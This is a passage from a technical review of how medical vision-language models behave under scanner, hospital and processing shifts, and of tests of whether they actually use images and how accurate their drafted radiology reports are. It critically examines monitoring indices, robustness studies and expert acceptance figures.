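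The simulations with classifiers don't include changes in prompts or in the model itself. The classifiers stayed fixed and gave the same output each time for the same image. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions again after several months, and 25.5% of its answers changed.

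## Experiments on distribution shift in medical vision-language models

The replay studies tested monitors on classifiers. In several newer experiments, researchers gave VLMs images from unfamiliar hospitals, scanners or processing software and compared the answers with existing labels. Almost all of these experiments used contrastive VLMs.

### One pathology model at two new hospitals

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested PathGen-CLIP, a contrastive VLM trained on 1.6 million pathology image-text pairs. The model decided whether small patches of lymph-node slides from patients with breast cancer contained tumour by comparing each patch with two prompts, one describing tumour and the other normal tissue. Guan and Zhou kept the model frozen, and its training data had not included these slides.

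The patches came from the benchmark *WILDS* (2020) and were collected at five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals used the same type of scanner, and their patches formed the reference set. The other two each used a different scanner. Staining also varied between hospitals, and *WILDS* cites evidence that staining is the main source of variation in similar data. Half the patches in every set contained tumour.

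Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each new hospital and measured each batch's distance from the reference set. Besides MMD, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another, and the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the reference set's spread. They divided each distance by the average for batches from the reference set.

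| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Hamamatsu | Philips |
| Patches | 34,904 | 85,054 |
| MMD and Wasserstein distance | about 25 times the baseline | about 25 times the baseline |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in margin index (explained below) | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Every distance measure would have raised an alarm at both hospitals, but the model got worse at only one of them. It did slightly better at the other, even though that hospital's data had shifted twice as far by Mahalanobis distance. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) notes that, of the five hospitals, this one had the most visually distinctive patches.

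The multiples are less alarming than they sound because the baseline, the distance between the reference set and random samples of itself, reflects only chance variation. The three reference hospitals probably differ from one another by several times that amount. The baseline also shrinks as batches grow, so larger batches from the same hospital would give a multiple above 25.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

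With two prompts, the model's probability of tumour is

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−α z·(t₁ − t₀))],

where z is the list of 512 numbers that represents the patch, t₁ and t₀ represent the tumour and normal prompts, and α is a constant. A new scanner can change z in many directions, but only a change along t₁ − t₀ affects the answer. The distance measures count changes in every direction. A large shift is therefore harmless to this model if it leaves z·(t₁ − t₀) alone, and harmful if it mixes tumour and normal patches along that direction. At hospital 4 the probabilities for both kinds of patch moved towards 50% and overlapped.

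Some scanner effects may be simpler than that. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) found that, in another pathology model, changing the scanner moved the features of all images by roughly the same amount in the same direction. In PathGen-CLIP, such a move would change α z·(t₁ − t₀) by about the same constant for every patch. The ranking of patches and the AUC would stay the same, but the model could still miss more tumours. If the constant were −1, a tumour patch that used to score 60% would score 36%, and the model would classify it as normal.

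A stable AUC is not enough to call a shift harmless. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 384 breast cancer slides, each scanned on five devices so that only the scanner differed. AUC often remained stable while calibration changed with the scanner. VLMs appeared more robust than the other models but did worse on the diagnostic tasks. Guan and Zhou report AUC but not sensitivity or specificity, so a drop in either could go unnoticed. A serious drop is less likely at hospital 5, where the tumour and normal patches still formed well-separated groups.

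### The confidence index

Since the distances could not separate the two hospitals, Guan and Zhou propose an index of how decided the model's answers are. It needs no labels and has two versions:

margin index = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|,

entropy index = 1 − average of H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The margin index and the entropy index are both 0 if every patch scores 50% and 1 if every patch scores 0% or 100%. A patch that scores 80% contributes 0.60 to the margin index and 0.28 to the entropy index, while a patch that scores 47% contributes 0.06 and 0.003. The monitor subtracts the reference set's value, and a negative result is a warning.

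The margin index fell in every batch from hospital 4 and rose in every batch from hospital 5. The entropy index moved in the same directions. These indices were more informative than any of the distances, but the warning at hospital 4 was faint. The margin index fell by 0.06, which means that probabilities moved only three percentage points closer to 50% on average, while AUC dropped by about 0.25. Confidence changed more at hospital 5, where nothing had gone wrong. Only the direction of the change was informative, so an alarm that reacted to any large change would have flagged the wrong hospital.

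Guan and Zhou describe a close relationship between confidence and performance. Their evidence comes from one model at two new hospitals, where the confidence index and AUC both fell at one and both rose at the other. If the index were equally likely to rise or fall regardless of AUC, the two would still move in the same direction at both hospitals one time in four.

The 20 batches per hospital add little to this. At hospital 4 they contain 100,000 patches drawn from a pool of 34,904, so the average patch appears in almost three batches. The patches come from only ten slides, and those from the same slide share a patient and staining. The close agreement between batches shows that 5,000 patches give a stable result for those ten slides, but not that another ten slides from the same hospital would give the same result, and it provides no evidence about a third hospital. A convincing test would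 need many hospitals and several models, and would count slides or patients instead of batches.

### How prevalence moves the index

Balanced classes hide another weakness. Let π be the share of patches with tumour, m₁ the average margin for tumour patches and m₀ the average margin for normal ones. Then

margin index = π m₁ + (1 − π) m₀.

A pure prevalence shift changes the index if the model is more confident about one class than the other, even though AUC, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, m₁ might be 0.50 and m₀ might be 0.80.

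| Share of tumour patches | Margin index | Change from balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | – |
| 10% | 0.77 | +0.12 |
| 70% | 0.59 | −0.06 |

Raising the share of tumour patches to 70% lowers the index as much as the harmful scanner at hospital 4 does. Reducing the share to 10% can hide a real problem. If the margins for both classes fell by 0.055 at the same time, the index would still rise by 0.065 and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

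Guan and Zhou place the boundary at 0.5 because their classes are balanced. A department that flags every patch with a predicted tumour probability above 0.1 could use 0.1 in the margin formula instead. But then a patch classified as tumour with certainty would contribute 1.8 and one classified as normal with certainty only 0.2, so the index would mostly track the number of tumours. The entropy version always treats 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty, whatever cut-off the department uses.

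Adjusting a model's confidence separately for each class only partly corrects estimates of its accuracy on new data. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) make these adjustments using labelled data from the original site, then estimate accuracy at a new one. When they limited a test set of everyday photographs to its two rarest classes, the estimates were off by 27.0 percentage points with one adjustment for all classes and by 21.7 with separate ones, an error that would still leave the estimate of little use to a hospital.

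### A stress test with chest X-rays

Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, examined how chest X-ray encoders transfer between public datasets. They trained on the NIH dataset and tested on CheXpert, using seven findings shared by both. An encoder pretrained on unlabelled chest X-rays reached an AUC of 0.87 when they trained only a classifier on top, and 0.88 when they also trained the encoder's last block. An encoder pretrained on everyday photographs reached 0.82 and 0.85 in the same two setups.

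This suggests that earlier exposure to X-rays helps. It doesn't show how much either encoder's AUC fell when the data changed, because the comparison includes no matching AUC for unseen NIH images. Each figure is also a single value. The researchers no longer have the results of individual training runs and don't claim statistical significance.

They also tried adversarial adaptation, in which a second network learns to tell which collection an image came from while the encoder is trained to prevent it. The method is appealing as a response to drift because it needs images from the new hospital but no labels. AUC on CheXpert rose early in training, then fell as they put more weight on the adversarial term. It may have fallen because the two collections differ partly in their patients' diseases, so an encoder that removes every difference also loses diagnostic information. A hospital without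 labels could not measure AUC, so it would have no way to know when to stop training.

Bouaziz and colleagues looked for traces of where images came from by training simple classifiers on the frozen features of images from another collection, OpenI. OpenI doesn't record which hospital took each image, so they used folder names instead. The features still carried information about the folder. The method that removed the most of this information also reduced diagnostic performance the most.

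The evidence from pathology is clearer, since folders may reflect something other than hospitals. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on data from 34 medical centres and found that non-medical features such as scanner and laboratory procedure affected all of them. According to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, the features revealed a slide's hospital of origin with 88–98% accuracy. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that most models grouped images more clearly by centre than by biological class.

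Other parts of the radiology study deserve less weight. The researchers trained a model to match X-rays with reports from PadChest, a Spanish-language collection, and then tested it on OpenI. The model placed the right report among its top ten for 0.20–0.22% of OpenI images, compared with 0.15% by chance. On PadChest, it did so for 0.22–0.26% of images, compared with 0.07% by chance. Because the model could barely do the task on familiar data, its performance had little room to fall on new data. Repeated wording across reports may explain part of the low scores, since the test counted an equivalent report as wrong if it belonged to another image.

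In a supplementary table, 13 image models have average AUCs of 0.48 to 0.51 on CheXpert, which is about chance level. CheXzero scored 0.56 in a related check, far below the 0.889 that Tiu and colleagues measured on their own test set. A fault in the labels or processing is more likely than the failure of so many models. The researchers do not base their conclusions on these results.

### CoDA: changes between the scanner and the model

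After a scanner records an image, viewing software can adjust its contrast, and export software can resize and compress it. In *CoDA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated uneven brightness from acquisition, changes in reconstruction and display, and loss of quality during delivery. They tested four contrastive VLMs on 200 brain MRI, 200 chest X-ray and 200 abdominal CT images, half of them with disease. For each image, software searched for the changes that most harmed the model's answer while keeping the image similar to the original. The table shows accuracy before and after the most damaging search.

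| Model | Brain MRI | Chest X-ray | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMed-CLIP | 81.5% → 44.0% | 64.0% → 24.5% | 57.5% → 22.0% |
| UniMed-CLIP | 65.0% → 44.0% | 58.5% → 42.5% | 54.0% → 8.5% |
| BMC-CLIP | 78.5% → 57.0% | 50.5% → 32.5% | 54.0% → 40.0% |
| Rad-CLIP | 93.0% → 50.5% | 85.5% → 28.0% | 50.0% → 30.0% |

Rad-CLIP's results on MRI and X-rays are the most worrying because the model was good at both tasks before the shift. The CT results mean much less because all four models started close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had almost no diagnostic ability to lose. In one CT comparison, changing only how the images were acquired raised BMC-CLIP's accuracy from 54% to 63%.

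These are worst cases, since the settings in ordinary export software are not chosen to make a model fail. The figures therefore don't measure how often routine processing would cause errors in a hospital. They show that models that did well on the original images can give wrong answers on altered versions that still look acceptable.

Chen and colleagues conclude that combined changes do more damage than any single kind. On brain MRI, BioMed-CLIP's accuracy fell to 75.5% with changes to acquisition alone, 57.0% with display alone, 76.5% with delivery alone and 44.0% with the full method. But the full method could use either single or combined changes, and for each image it kept whichever did the most harm, so it was almost bound to come out worst. If the three single changes had fooled the model on entirely different images, picking the most harmful one for each image would have lowered accuracy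 to 46.0% without any combinations. The results are therefore weak evidence that changes reinforce one another.

Of the three kinds of change, display changes did the most damage in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and image type, and tied for the most in the other. Hospitals that log scanner replacements should also log changes to viewing and conversion software.

The researchers also tested a repair that keeps the image encoder frozen and trains one added matrix on unaltered images. The better version uses a second model as a guide to how parts of an image should relate to each other. The repair raised accuracy on the altered images for all three image types, but accuracy stayed clearly below its original level, especially for X-rays and CT. The test reused images that the software had altered to cause errors in the unrepaired models, so it doesn't show how the repaired models would perform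 under other changes.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues used generative VLMs as an input alarm, asking them to judge whether each image could plausibly have come from clinical imaging. Commercial general models did fairly well on unaltered images but much worse on altered ones, where they were often wrong with high confidence. The medical models, which included MedGemma, scored 0% on altered images of all three types, the same as a checker that accepted every image.

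### Flagging individual unfamiliar images

Most of the monitors so far compare groups of images. A few wrong scans among thousands would hardly change a group average, so a hospital may also want to check each image separately. Ju, Zhou and colleagues presented a way to do this with text prompts at the 2025 MICCAI conference on medical imaging (*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*).

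The method starts with the prompts for the classes a model is meant to recognise. If sⱼ is the similarity between an image and prompt j, and τ is a constant, the image's unfamiliarity score is

−maxⱼ [exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)].

An image that clearly matches one prompt gets a low score, and an image that matches none in particular gets a higher one. The researchers extended the method by replacing bare class names with several levels of description. They had ChatGPT-4o write captions that mention the disease, the organ, the type of image and visible signs. For diabetic retinopathy, the captions mention small bulges in blood vessels and bleeding in the retina.

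Each model had two familiar classes, such as healthy and diabetic eyes. The unfamiliar images showed other diseases, the familiar classes in a different organ or type of image (CT instead of X-ray, for example), or everyday objects. The table gives the AUC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, first with simple prompts and then with the layered prompts.

| Unfamiliar images | Retina (FLAIR) | Chest (UniMed-CLIP) | Tissue slides (QuiltNet) |
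|---|---|---|---|
| Other diseases | 0.539 → 0.667 | 0.537 → 0.711 | 0.559 → 0.630 |
| Different image type or organ | 0.424 → 0.877 | 0.759 → 0.825 | 0.398 → 0.375 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.764 → 0.824 | 0.629 → 0.351 | 0.519 → 0.593 |

Layered prompts helped in seven of the nine comparisons, and greatly in one. They did least well on diseases the model doesn't know, where a clinician might need them most. The best AUC for these diseases was 0.711, so when an unfamiliar case is compared with a known one, the unfamiliar case would look more familiar nearly three times in ten. The changes in image type were much larger than the change from replacing a scanner, so the results do not show that the method would notice a new scanner of the same kind.

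An AUC below 0.5 means the model was usually more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. With layered prompts, UniMed-CLIP was more confident about everyday photographs than chest X-rays. Ju and colleagues observe that some medical VLMs put all such photographs into one class with high confidence. A general CLIP model detected these photographs almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99, although it could not tell healthy eyes from diabetic ones. A hospital could therefore use a general model to reject obviously wrong files before passing the rest to a medical model.

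### Input alarms and output alarms

Hospital 5 is a counterexample to the idea that a large input shift always means worse performance. Two hospitals fit the claim that confidence falls when performance does, but that is far too few to establish a general rule.

A small measured distance between training images and new images does not guarantee that a model will still perform well. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, trained models to find dividing cells in breast tumours. The models' average F1 score fell from 0.683 on images from the scanner used in training to 0.325 on images from another scanner. A standard measure of distance between the images did not reflect this drop. Still, an alarm about a new scanner is worth investigating. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that a change of scanner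 reduced performance in 11 of 14 settings, most severely for MRI and least for CT.

Models can remain confident when their answers are wrong. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) moved two chest X-ray classifiers from CheXpert to a Boston hospital's images. AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.13, yet average confidence in the wrong answers was 70% to 83%. Recalibrating the classifiers on CheXpert data raised that confidence to 74% to 86%. The researchers did not track average confidence over all answers, so the study does not directly test the margin index. But recalibration alone can change that index without changing AUC. An adjustment of the size they used turns a score of 70% into about 74%, which raises its contribution to the index from 0.40 to 0.485.

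Shortcuts are more dangerous. HealthCapital describes a model that confidently called a malignant patch normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. If a new scanner had the same effect on every slide, the confidence index would rise while the model missed tumours. Generative VLMs could also give confident answers that ignore the image. None of these experiments tested a confidence index on drafted reports.

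An input alarm is therefore best used to decide when to check the model, and a fall in confidence to decide how urgently. The check should go ahead even if the index is steady or rising. It can be small when the suspected loss is large. Expert labels on 50 tumour and 50 normal patches would estimate a true AUC of 0.70 to within about 0.10 either way, which is precise enough to reveal a fall like the one at hospital 4. The patches should come from many slides, or the estimate will be less precise than it looks.

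## Tests of whether answers depend on the image and whether reports are correct

A generative VLM can answer a question about an X-ray confidently, and often correctly, without using the X-ray. If most of the patients in a test set have the finding named in the question, a model that always answers "yes" will usually be right. Researchers look for such problems with two checks that don't need labels. They rephrase the question to see whether the answer stays the same, and they remove the image to see whether the answer changes.

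### Rephrasing the question and removing the image

*Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) combined the two checks on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Each question had five rewordings, which changed its vocabulary, sentence structure, use of negation or specificity. An answer counted as stable only if no rewording changed it, and the flip rate is the share of questions with unstable answers. This standard is strict. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the flip rate would be 23%. Some changes may also be justified, since a more specific question can have a different correct answer.

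They then ran each question without the image and sorted the answers into four categories. Answers that changed without the image were "ideal" if stable and "fragile" if unstable. Answers that stayed the same were "dangerous" if stable and "worst" if unstable.

The study covered three versions of MedGemma 4B and two of LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model. The tuned versions used LoRA in five of MedGemma's 34 layers ("targeted") or in all of them ("full"). The study used 98 questions from MIMIC-CXR, about half with the answer "yes", and 861 from PadChest, 81% with the answer "yes". LLaVA-Rad gave usable results on 78 of the MIMIC-CXR questions and 732 of the PadChest questions.

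| Model and data | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MIMIC-CXR* | | | | |
| MedGemma, original | 31.6% | 13.3% | 25.5% | 29.6% |
| MedGemma, targeted LoRA | 21.4% | 13.3% | 58.2% | 7.1% |
| MedGemma, full LoRA | 17.3% | 2.0% | 78.6% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-Rad, original | 3.9% | 16.7% | 65.4% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-Rad, LoRA | 21.8% | 10.3% | 56.4% | 11.5% |
| *PadChest* | | | | |
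| MedGemma, original | 9.3% | 47.9% | 9.1% | 33.8% |
| MedGemma, targeted LoRA | 2.7% | 25.6% | 53.8% | 18.0% |
| MedGemma, full LoRA | 15.4% | 6.0% | 60.7% | 17.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad, original | 0.0% | 0.7% | 98.5% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad, LoRA | 29.9% | 5.2% | 44.7% | 20.2% |

On MIMIC-CXR, full LoRA training cut MedGemma's flip rate from 42.9% to 4.1%, while the share of dangerous answers rose from 25.5% to 78.6%. This is unsurprising because the training objective penalised any difference between the model's yes/no probabilities for a question and for its rewording, but did not reward correct answers. A model that always answered "yes" with the same probability would have met this objective perfectly.

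The rise in dangerous answers overstates the change in how the model used images. The number of dangerous answers grew by 52, but the "worst" category shrank by 27, so about half of the net rise reflects greater stability among answers that already stayed the same without the image. The share of all answers that stayed the same without the image, whether stable or not, still rose substantially, from 55% to 81%.

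On PadChest, LoRA training had the opposite effect on LLaVA-Rad, raising its flip rate from 1.5% to 25.4% and cutting its dangerous answers from 98.5% to 44.7%. Training for consistency therefore doesn't always increase dangerous answers or improve consistency on another hospital's images.

Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, the flip rate and the share of dangerous answers correlated at −0.89. This is partly due to the definitions, because an unstable answer cannot count as dangerous. In the published counts, the correlation between the flip rate and the share of all answers that stayed the same without the image is about −0.83, but only about −0.5 if the two most extreme PadChest results are excluded.

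### Confidence and accuracy of the dangerous answers

On PadChest, between 82.5% and 99.6% of the dangerous answers were correct in four of the five model versions, and 54.7% were correct in MedGemma with full LoRA. The dangerous answers were more confident on average than the fragile answers. A hospital that reviewed only uncertain answers would miss most of the dangerous ones, and they would raise the model's score on a confidence index like the one tested on pathology slides.

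The difference in confidence is partly automatic, because a new wording can easily change an answer whose probability is near 50%. Unstable answers therefore tend to be uncertain, whatever makes them unstable. But a hospital that filters by confidence would still accept the dangerous answers.

### What a perfect reader would score

A model can use the image and still give the same answer it would give without it. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every PadChest question when it has no image. If it read every image perfectly, it would still answer "yes" to the 81% of questions for which "yes" is correct, and the test would label all of those answers dangerous. More generally, a model that reads images perfectly matches the text-only answers exactly as often as those answers are correct. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that their measure is an upper bound on reliance on text, but they still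 recommend flagging any model with more than 50% dangerous answers.

The paper's own PadChest results show how badly that rule can fail. For a yes-or-no question, an answer that changes when the image is removed must be right in one condition and wrong in the other, so accuracy without images can be calculated from the accuracy in each category. The original MedGemma was right about 98% of the time without images and 42.3% of the time with them. Adding the image changed 492 answers, 486 of them from right to wrong. The model could evidently get most answers from the wording of the questions, perhaps because questions about a specific finding nearly always had the answer "yes". Under the 50% rule, this version of MedGemma would pass with 9.1% dangerous answers, while a perfect reader with the same text-only answers would fail with about 98%.

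The MIMIC-CXR result is better evidence that the model neglects images. Half the correct answers were "yes", so a model that read every image correctly would match about half of the text-only answers, unless the wording of the questions gave clues. The original MedGemma matched 55%, which is no sign of neglect. After full LoRA training it matched 81%, which is too far above half to be chance even with only 98 questions, so the training probably made the model use the images less.

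Sadanandan and Behzadan also replaced each image with five random ones. Between 78% and 97% of dangerous answers stayed the same, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 26% to 77% of ideal ones. This supports their interpretation, but they did not match the replacement images to the originals by finding, so it is unclear how many answers should have changed.

### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

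A stronger test controls what the replacement image contains. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, took each question that a system had answered correctly and replaced the X-ray twice. One replacement came from another patient with the same correct answer, and the other from a patient with the opposite answer. Their summary score is

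score = % of answers kept after the same-answer swap + % changed after the opposite-answer swap − 100.

A perfect reader scores 100 and a system that always answers "yes" scores 0, however common the finding is. The table covers all eight systems. Accuracy is based on 2,548 questions for every system except the image-only classifier, which answered 1,852. The reported scores can differ slightly from the formula's results because some systems didn't answer every question.

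| System | Accuracy | Kept, same answer | Changed, opposite answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 72.2% | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B, text only | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
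| DeepSeek-R1 7B, text only | 40.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Every answer LLaVA-Med gave was "yes". Mistral changed its answers about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed. MedGemma 27B, which received no images, was more accurate than both. Its accuracy was 91.8% on a subset of 452 questions in which the finding was always present. Accuracy on such a subset barely measures whether a model uses the image.

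Three multimodal systems clearly used the X-rays but kept about half of their correct answers after the opposite-answer swap. They may have misread the X-rays more than ignored them, since the image-only classifier, which receives no question text, also kept 40% of its correct answers after the same swap. A score near zero is therefore a clear warning, but a score of 30 could result from either misreading or ignoring the image. The replacement X-rays also differed in other findings and in medical devices, so a model could respond to a breathing tube instead of the disease.

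Lotfinia and colleagues did not test the LoRA versions of MedGemma. Running this swap on those versions would be a good way to measure how much the consistency training reduced image use.

The study also used a black rectangle to hide the region that a radiologist had marked as evidence. MedGemma 1.5 then changed 33.5% of its correct answers and Qwen3-VL changed 17.5%. Two radiologists who read a smaller set under similar conditions changed 38.4% and 13.3% of theirs. Evidence often remains outside the rectangle, so a low rate of change does not reliably show that a model ignores the image. MedGemma's confidence was also a poor guide to which correct answers would change, averaging 95.0% for those that did and 99.7% for those that did not.

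On 200 balanced cases, the two radiologists were 86.0% and 82.0% accurate, compared with 50.0% to 73.0% for the systems. The radiologists saw sharper images (512 pixels across instead of 224), which may explain part of the gap.

### Why image-removal results differ

Other studies of image removal vary widely in how much they find accuracy depends on the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) found that replacing the image lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical question sets, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), blank images lowered accuracy by roughly 25% for all five models tested, and scores for the written reasoning by 30% to 51%. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik, 2026) found that models scored above chance on specialist exam questions from the answer choices alone.

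Much of the disagreement probably comes from the questions and from each model's default answers. When Lotfinia and colleagues showed the three image-using multimodal systems random noise or a photograph of a cat, every answer they gave about a finding was "no", so their remaining accuracy was the share of answered questions for which "no" was correct. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), MedGemma 4B without an image almost always chose "no pathology seen", which made it accurate on normal scans and nearly useless on abnormal ones. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports that the accuracy of two models fell to 21.9% without images, on questions where guessing would give 25%, and attributes this to a tendency to choose the same answer position.

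A change in average accuracy can also understate how many answers changed. If removing the images from 100 questions turns 20 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by only 8 points, although 32 answers changed. *JMed48k* (2026) avoids this by counting how many of 2,579 Japanese licensing-exam questions fall into each of four groups: right with and without the image, right only with it, right only without it, and wrong both times.

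### Scores for written reports

A report has no single yes-or-no answer, so software usually scores a model's draft against a report that a radiologist wrote. Older scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count shared words. Suppose the radiologist wrote "small left pleural effusion". The draft "small right pleural effusion" shares three of its four words with that report. The draft "a little fluid around the left lung" is much closer in meaning but shares only one of its seven words.

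Finding-based scores compare clinical content. CheXbert converts each report into 14 standard labels, such as "effusion present", which do not record the side. RadGraph F1 extracts clinical terms and the links between them, such as which side an effusion is on. It then computes

F1 = 2 × matching items / (items in draft + items in original).

In a simplified count, "small left pleural effusion" contains four terms and three links. A draft that says "right" instead of "left" matches three terms and two links, which gives an F1 of 10/14, or 0.71. The error lowers the RadGraph F1 score, but it gets no extra weight even though it could lead a doctor to drain the wrong side of the chest.

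*Anatomy-Guided Radiology Report Generation With Pathology-Aware Regional Prompts* (Gao, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) compared automated scores with expert ratings. The two measures ranked two of the tested models, RGRG and CheXagent, in opposite orders.

| | RGRG | CheXagent |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU-1) | 0.373 | 0.200 |
| Findings (CheXbert F1) | 0.447 | 0.348 |
| Expert accuracy rating, out of 5 | 3.23 | 3.55 |
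| Reports experts judged dangerous | 14% | 3% |

Automated scores based on word overlap and those based on findings were both higher for the model that experts rated as less accurate and more dangerous. A hospital that used either kind of score to choose between the two models would have picked the wrong one.

### The RadVLM assessment

*Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (Alzughaibi, 2026) scored reports section by section. RadVLM, an open radiology model, wrote the reports for 3,000 chest X-rays from Open-I, a public collection from Indiana. It first wrote the Findings, which describe the image, and then used them to write the Impression, a short conclusion.

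The Findings had an average RadGraph F1 of 0.251, and published scores for similar systems range from about 0.15 to 0.49. A score of 0.251 does not mean that three-quarters of the content was wrong, because a correct report would lose points for using different words from the reference report. Alzughaibi argues that even a faithful report could not reach 1 because the extraction software scores only about 0.73 to 0.82, but a report identical to the reference would score 1 because the software would make the same mistakes on both.

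For the Impressions, Alzughaibi used BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning with a language model. The average score was 0.498, and its correlation with the RadGraph F1 of the Findings was only 0.178. An increase of 0.10 in BERTScore was associated with an increase of about 0.033 in RadGraph F1, and for the longest Impressions the two scores were not significantly related. A fluent Impression therefore gave little assurance that the detailed Findings were correct. However, the scores applied to different sections, so the weak correlation reflects differences between the sections as well as between the scores.

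A radiologist also reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases. Some reports had several problems.

| Problem | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Generic wording | 41 |
| Missed subtle findings | 23 |
| Missing or wrongly linked details | 19 |
| Unnecessary alarms | 12 |
| Language errors or cut-off sentences | 11 |
| Main message not clear in the Impression | 9 |
| Wrong side | 6 |
| Reversed certainty or negation | 5 |

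Wrong-side and negation errors were rare in this sample but are among the most serious. The estimates are rough because six cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 12%, and a second radiologist might have counted differently. The study tested one model with one set of prompts on one dataset, so the rates may not apply to other systems or hospitals. The study is still evidence that these errors occur in readable reports.

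### Whether experts accept the drafts

The best-known figure for how often radiologists find AI-written reports acceptable comes from a study by Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in September 2025. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* reports that seven thoracic radiologists judged 88.4% of AI-written chest X-ray reports acceptable with no revision or minor revision, compared with 89.2% of radiologists' reports. They judged 66.8% of the AI-written reports and 75.7% of the radiologists' reports acceptable with no revision. The model was KARA-CXR, from Soombit.ai. According to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), the X-rays came from 1,539 people in intensive care, an emergency department, health check-ups and a public outpatient dataset. The comparison with radiologists excluded the intensive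 care X-rays.

The AI and radiologists' reports were similarly acceptable but differed in their errors. For abnormalities that needed referral, the AI reports had a sensitivity of 81.2% and a specificity of 81.0%, compared with 59.4% and 93.6% for the radiologists' reports. If 100 of 1,000 patients had such an abnormality, the AI reports would correctly identify about 22 more of those patients than the radiologists' reports, but would also produce about 113 more false alarms. Whether the additional detections justify the additional false alarms depends on the clinic. Most of the radiologists surveyed did not consider the AI reports reliable enough to replace their own.

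*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 478 emergency patients. Three thoracic radiologists rated every report without being told who or what had written it.

| | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, at most minor revision | 74.3% | 84.5% | 71.4% | 65.6% | 63.7% | 41.1% |
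| Acceptable as written | 43.5% | 58.2% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 39.7% | 25.3% |
| Unacceptable, clinically significant miss | 13.9% | 5.3% | 16.8% | 24.5% | 25.9% | 43.0% |
| Hallucination | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.4% | 17.4% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Median length in words | 5 | 10 | 275 | 19 | 46 | 32 |

AIRead's reports did better than the radiologists' original reports, many of which residents had written. At least one of the study's authors is affiliated with Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. Differences in length weakened the blinding, because a reader could easily tell a 275-word MedGemma report from a five-word one. The study defined "hallucination" as information that one frontal X-ray could not provide, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, so an invented effusion would count as a detection error.

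Radiologists' reports were acceptable 89.2% of the time in Hwang's study and 74.3% of the time in this one, under similar definitions. The difference must come from the patients, the report writers or the reviewers. An acceptability rate for AI reports therefore means little unless the same reviewers rate human reports on similar patients. Even then, the result may not apply to another hospital. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a study in which at least half of the raters judged AI reports equal to or better than clinicians' in 77.7% of cases from one dataset and 56.1% from another.

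Reviewers' behavior can also change over time. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study in which five radiologists approved more drafts without revision as the study went on. The researchers suggested that the radiologists' confidence in the AI had grown. A monitor that tracked only approvals would have recorded this as an improvement in the model.

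Outside chest X-rays, missed findings can matter more than invented ones. *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* tested AI reports on heart-artery imaging, and blinded readers rated 76% of them usable, compared with 88% of the operators' reports. Invented findings were about equally common in both. Nearly all the unacceptable AI reports had missed a serious narrowing near the start of a major artery. Software that checks only whether each statement in a report is supported would not detect such an omission.

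### Continuous checks and expert time

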